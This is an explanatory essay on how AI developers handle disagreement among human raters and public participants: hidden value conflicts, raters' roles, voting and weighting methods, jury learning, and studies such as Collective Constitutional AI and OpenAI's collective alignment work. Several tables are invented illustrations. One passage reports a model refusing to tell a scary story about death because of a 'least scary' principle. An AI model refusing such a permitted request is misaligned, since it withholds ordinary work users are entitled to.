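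The evidence for a preference for consensus is indirect because the models chose between cultures, not between settling a conflict and leaving it open. An OpenAI model wrote all the advice, so the Nordic options may have been more appealing, although human reviewers checked that every option was reasonable. The models also mentioned gender equality in only 5.7% of their explanations, which is surprisingly low if egalitarian values drove their choices. The study has no human answers for comparison, used only English and left out specialised reasoning models. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

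Rahman and Salam recommend that models present several options and explain which values favour each. This is sensible advice even if the preference for consensus turns out to be weak, because it lets users see what they would give up.

### Suggestions that raters see first

An AI that suggests an answer can also influence raters before they disagree. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) asked 18 people to mark events in videos and label them normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five in which an AI system had already proposed events and labels. Six people labelled each of the 30 videos.

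| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time per video | 190 seconds | 146 seconds |
| Agreement between pairs of people | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Spread in when events end | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Variety of event labels (entropy) | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Variety of normal and abnormal labels (entropy) | 0.64 | 0.60 |

People worked faster and agreed more, while the variety of labels hardly changed. Gutiérrez and colleagues think the suggestions mainly helped people agree on when events began and ended. People left only 24% of the suggestions unchanged and reversed the normal or abnormal label on 32%.

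The entropy figures are weak evidence because they pool all the labels given to a video. Suppose everyone agrees that the first half of a video is normal and the second half abnormal. Half of the pooled labels are then "normal", just as they would be if half the people called the whole video normal and the other half called it all abnormal. Entropy is the same in both cases, although people agree completely in the first and are evenly divided in the second. Disagreement could therefore have fallen without changing this measure.

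The researchers say that the study is too small to rule out subtler influence, such as a person adjusting a suggestion they would never have thought of. Its subject also differs from value conflicts between chatbot users, but its design would work well for studying them. A developer could show a suggested label to half of the raters and compare the two groups' answers on each disputed item. If the suggestion mainly changes the answers of people who would have held a minority view, the added agreement is hiding a conflict.

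### Signs of a hidden conflict

One sign of hidden disagreement is that people endorse the same words but apply them differently. The panel of ten that agreed on "truthful while respecting users' beliefs" can test its agreement by judging specific cases. The results below are invented.

| What the user says | Members who want a correction | Chance that two members agree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vaccines cause autism | 10 | 100% |
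| The Earth is flat | 9 | 80% |
| The Earth is 6,000 years old, as my faith teaches | 5 | 44% |
| My late husband is watching over me | 1 | 80% |

All ten panel members support the sentence, and they agree about most of the cases. But they are split five to five on whether the religious claim needs a correction. If five members also wanted a correction before they wrote the sentence, drafting it did nothing to resolve that conflict.

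Another sign is that dissent returns when raters see a case the guideline doesn't mention. Suppose the rule on deflection has raised agreement to 94%, and the developer then shows the 100 raters a reply that answers a falsehood with a joke. Forty raters call it unsafe. The developer should check how many of them were among the 40 who wanted a correction earlier. If the two judgments were unrelated, only about 16 of the earlier objectors would object again by chance. If 36 do, the old conflict probably remains under the new rule.

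Neither sign is conclusive, because people can also disagree about a case when they have misunderstood the text. The developer can ask them to explain their choices without using "respect" or "safe", as in Chalmers's test. If panel members left a case open on purpose, they can say so in the text, for example by adding "We disagree about whether the chatbot should correct claims that a user's religion teaches." Anyone who later labels such a case will then know that the panel hasn't decided it.

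## Deciding real conflicts in the open

When a panel leaves a disagreement about religious claims unresolved, someone still has to choose the chatbot's reply. Whether raters' votes should decide it depends on what the developer recruited the raters to do.

### One dissenting rater in three roles

Suppose a company's staff think a chatbot should politely change the subject when a user says something false (reply A). A rater who understands the question and knows the facts would rather the chatbot correct the user (reply B). The rater's choice means something different under each of Coyne's three roles.

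| Rater's role | What the choice of B is | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | An error, because the designers would choose A | Overrule it |
| Give evidence about what the public thinks | Data, because it shows that one more person favours corrections | Record it and report how many people agree |
| Hold authority as a representative of the public | A vote for B | Count it, and follow the result even if the staff dislike it |

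The roles also call for different raters. OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT to extend its researchers' judgment, so it favored applicants who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Choosing voters that way would rig the vote. In Coyne's view, raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the company accepts their decision as binding. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Its members are supposed to represent people who disagree, so high agreement among them would not be a sign of quality.

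Coyne recommends choosing raters' role separately for each kind of question. Raters should give evidence about whether a medication dose is correct or whether the community finds a word offensive. The company can decide on the chatbot's tone, because it has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Who won the 2020 US election is a factual question, but he would give the public authority over whether a chatbot answers it, because refusing to answer is a political choice.

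If reasonable people persistently disagree and no outside standard settles the question, Coyne thinks either the company or the public may decide. Company control makes it clear who is responsible for any harm, while public control makes the decision more legitimate. The worst arrangement is to claim to use one while actually using the other. If a company says the public chose a rule but has filtered out raters who disagreed with its staff, responsibility appears to move to the public while the company keeps most of the control. Coyne compares this to what other philosophers call "agency laundering".

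### The hundred raters, asked again

In the example of 100 raters, the first vote was 60–40 for changing the subject. Suppose the developer now tells the raters to judge only the chatbot's reply, reports that changing the subject does not make users drop a falsehood, and has them vote again.

| What lay behind the first vote | First vote (A–B) | Second vote (A–B) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judged the user's message instead of the reply | 4–16 | 10–10 |
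| Had no settled view | 5–5 | Set aside |
| Wrongly believed that changing the subject works | 20–0 | 6–14 |
| Had settled values | 31–19 | 31–19 |
| **Total** | **60–40** | **47–43** |

The reward gap under the Bradley–Terry formula falls from 0.405 to ln(47/43) ≈ 0.089, so the model now predicts that 52% of raters prefer A. Most of A's original lead came from the false belief.

Setting aside the ten people with no settled view makes little difference, because with their votes the count would be 52–48 and the gap 0.080. Excluding the 40 raters who had misread the question or believed something false would matter much more. It would leave a vote of 31–19 and a gap of 0.49, making A look even more popular than it did at the start. Those 40 people had values too, and the developer could learn them only by asking again.

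If the 90 raters are a random sample of users, the share of all users who prefer A is probably between 42% and 63%, so the developer can't tell which side has the majority. In this invented example no confusion remains, so the split is a real value conflict.

### Ways to settle a near-even split

| Method | Result for these raters | Can it set one rule for everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins by four votes | Yes |
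| Weighting by group | Either reply, depending on the weights | Yes |
| Jury of modelled raters | Either reply, depending on who gets the seats | Yes |
| Personalization | Each user chooses whether to receive corrections | No |
| Showing several views | The chatbot describes the evidence and the user's position | Only for questions that a description can answer |
| Published ruling with reasons | Whichever reply the named decider chooses | Yes |

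Majority vote is the usual default. Coyne notes that many people think it gives the losers a reason to accept the result, especially if they vote on many issues and can expect to win some. That reason is weaker for a group that loses every time, such as a small religious minority in a series of votes about religion.

Weighting can protect such a group, but somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose 60 of the 90 raters live in country X, where B leads 33–27, and 30 live in country Y, where A leads 20–10. If the two countries count equally, A gets 56% of the weighted vote. If 80% of the chatbot's users live in X and the developer weights the votes to match, A gets 49% and loses. A developer should publish the weights before seeing the votes. Otherwise, when a vote is this close, the developer may choose the weights that make its preferred option win.

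Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer make this choice by filling a jury. The method has four steps:

1. The developer decides how many seats go to raters with particular characteristics.
2. A model learns to predict how each rater in the dataset would judge a new item.
3. The software fills the seats many times with randomly chosen raters who fit, and averages the predicted judgments of each jury.
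4. The median of these averages becomes the verdict.

A 12-person jury with six seats for each country would give A an average of 56%, and one with ten seats for X would give A 49%. Anyone can understand a list of seats and object to it, which is the method's advantage over ordinary weighting. Coyne classes the method under authority because it is about who should decide. But the jurors are only predictions of real people, and those people never hear each other's arguments. A modelled juror also inherits its rater's mistakes. If a rater judged the user's messages instead of the replies, the model will probably predict the same misreading for new items, so a developer should clarify the question before building the jury.

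Personalization removes the need for a common rule when a reply affects only the person who receives it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates *hard rules*, which users and developers can't override, from *defaults*, which they can. The hard rules mostly forbid help with things like catastrophic or physical harm. Tone and level of detail are defaults, and so is objectivity, though users must ask explicitly to override it.

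The dispute about corrections fits neither category well. A setting that turns corrections on or off would give the 47 almost everything they want. But the 43 want the chatbot to correct other people, and someone who believes the Earth is flat is unlikely to turn corrections on. If the 43 are right that falsehoods also harm people who never use the chatbot, the developer needs one rule for everyone.

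Showing several views suits questions that users want to think through for themselves, such as whether a universal basic income would help the economy. It can't settle what a chatbot should do when asked to write a political message aimed at a particular voter, because the chatbot either writes the message or doesn't.

When one rule must bind everyone, a representative panel or a jury whose makeup is published can choose it by vote, and a published ruling can explain it. OpenAI compares its model specification to a constitution supplemented by case law and argues that published rules help people coordinate even when they disagree. Published rules are also harder to change quietly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly argues that the public can debate the written principles of constitutional AI more easily than the choices of crowd workers. However, a LawAI commentary notes that not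 all AI developers have adopted a constitution.

If the company has promised to follow the vote, reply A has to win, even by four votes. If the raters were only giving evidence, the company could publish a ruling like this one:

> When a user states a falsehood in passing, the chatbot should briefly correct it. Of 90 raters with a settled view, 47 preferred to change the subject and 43 preferred a correction, which is too close to show what most users want. The policy team chose to correct because users can ignore a correction they don't want but can't notice that one is missing. This decision goes against people who dislike unrequested corrections. We will review it in six months.

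Someone who disagrees can challenge the stated reason, for instance by showing that users who are corrected leave the chatbot for worse sources.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to write the principles for a chatbot. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region and had some familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that training on principles couldn't meet, which left 275 statements.

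An algorithm sorted the participants into two opinion groups based on their votes. The researchers then scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*:

GAC = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, the score is 0.765. If 95% and 60% agree, it is 0.57, even though a large majority of participants may support the statement. The researchers chose an effective cut-off of 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the constitution Anthropic was using for Claude.

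*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes this process as a kind of majority rule, though the cut-off is stricter because at least 72% of each group has to agree. Up to 28% of a group can still lose. The cut-off protects groups from being outvoted but leaves their real conflicts undecided. One statement put the common good before individual rights, and another put individual liberty before collective welfare. The groups disagreed about both, so the researchers included neither. Under the finished constitution, the model should encourage "the common good" and respect "human autonomy", but no principle ranks one above the other. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model, and that choosing them will need much more human input.

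They also report low polarization. The median score on their index was 0.25, which corresponds to a split of about 88% to 12% if nobody passes. This is reasonable evidence of common ground on general principles. But participants saw no examples of what the chatbot would do, and the researchers acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

To test whether the principles mattered, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and language, and human raters found them about equally helpful. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it wasn't, while the other said it had no view on such claims. The public model also refused to tell a very scary story about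 death, apparently because one of its principles favoured the "least scary" response. A principle that nearly everyone supports in the abstract can therefore have effects that some of its supporters would reject. These two responses are selected examples, and the study didn't directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

The public voted on the principles, but the researchers wrote the first 21 statements, moderated the rest, set the cut-off and turned the results into instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) came later and has a more conventional origin. It sets out Anthropic's own intentions for the model, lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges feedback from outside reviewers.

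### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people to judge replies instead of principles. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. They ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their choices. An OpenAI model then ranked the same replies according to the company's model specification, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The biggest differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

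OpenAI's categories for its proposed changes resemble the distinction between miscommunication and real conflict. A proposal was a "clarification" if participants wanted something the specification already supported but its wording left open to interpretation. It was a "change of principle" if they wanted something the specification opposed. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt.

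According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals at scale. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults, which participants had supported, until it had done more research and product development.

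Participants may not really have disagreed with OpenAI about political targeting. They judged single replies and, as OpenAI notes, didn't necessarily consider effects on society. OpenAI could have told half of them about the risk and then asked everyone again. This would have helped show whether the dispute was about facts or whether OpenAI was overruling the participants' values.

OpenAI concentrated on preferences that many participants shared and left the conflicts between participants for later research. It also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence and the company kept the authority. OpenAI was open about this, so it avoided the worst form of agency laundering.

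### Newer ways of recording reasons

OpenAI later released more of what the participants had said. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria for a good reply. Some criteria came from the researchers and others from participants, who rated them from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The ratings give some idea of how much each person cares about each criterion.

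The dataset comes in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other, while the core version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full version includes requests that the chatbot state a clear moral objection and requests that it stay neutral and non-judgmental. The core version omits both and keeps points that both sides could accept, such as a warning about the legal risks.

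Testing accuracy against the crowd's average ranking would not show what the core version leaves out, because averaging had already hidden most of the disagreement. In a follow-up study with 982 people, the core criteria ordered pairs of replies the same way as the average ranking 76% of the time, compared with 75% for the full criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views in their sample. Releasing both versions lets other people see which conflicts were left out of the core version.

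Other projects collect reasons as well as choices. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating a constitution from people's reasons and values. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* reports an earlier trial in which 500 Americans considered divisive cases, such as a user who wants advice about an abortion. The trial aimed to identify the participants' wisest moral intuitions and arrange them in a "moral graph". *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) treats collecting values and reconciling them as separate problems. This separation is useful because a developer who has collected everyone's reasons perfectly may still have to choose between them.

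In the largest recent exercise, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans about their attitudes to AI in November and December 2025, and it plans to repeat the survey regularly. A sample that large can show precisely how opinion differs between groups, but an attitude survey doesn't give respondents a vote on a rule.

### When to stop clarifying

A developer rarely knows for certain whether a disagreement is a real conflict. A developer who mistakes a real conflict for confusion will write a definition or explain the facts again until one side's values disappear from the data. The opposite mistake is to hold a vote on a question people would have agreed about if they had understood it.

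Let p be the chance that the remaining disagreement is a real conflict. M is the cost of missing a real conflict, and W is the cost of a ruling wasted on confusion. Adjudication has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as

p > W / (W + M)

Suppose that in the dispute about corrections M is 6 and W is 4, in any unit. The developer should adjudicate if the chance of a real conflict is above 4/10, or 40%. In a dispute over how long an answer about necklaces should be, M might be only 1. If W is still 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%, and below that the developer should keep looking for a misunderstanding or let users choose.

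Higher stakes lower the threshold only if they raise M by a larger factor than W. If a dispute about suicidal users raises M to 36 and leaves W at 4, the threshold falls to 10%. But a bad ruling in that dispute could also do great harm, and if that raises W to 24, the threshold returns to 40%.

The higher stakes in that case justify more testing. Suppose p is 70%. In the dispute about corrections, adjudicating now has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so even a test that removed all doubt would be worth no more than that. With both losses six times as large, the same test could be worth up to 7.2. A developer might reasonably pay for another round of interviews about suicidal users but not about flat-Earth believers.

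Reversibility can move the threshold in either direction, depending on which mistake is easier to undo.

| Situation in the dispute about corrections | M | W | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither mistake is easy to undo | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| The ruling expires after six months, which halves the cost of a wasted ruling | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| The developer keeps everyone's first answers and can restore them, which halves the cost of a missed conflict | 3 | 4 | 57% |

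A temporary ruling makes it safer to adjudicate early. Keeping the first answers makes it safer to try another clarification, but only if somebody will look at those answers again. Neither method can undo some mistakes, such as a harmful reply a user has already acted on.

W and M are themselves value judgments, and a developer may underestimate what a minority stands to lose, so it can ask both sides for their own estimates. Suppose the developer still puts W at 4, while one side puts M at 2 and the other at 12. The thresholds are then 67% and 25%. If the second vote and follow-up interviews have made the developer 90% sure that the 47–43 split is a real conflict, it should adjudicate under either estimate.
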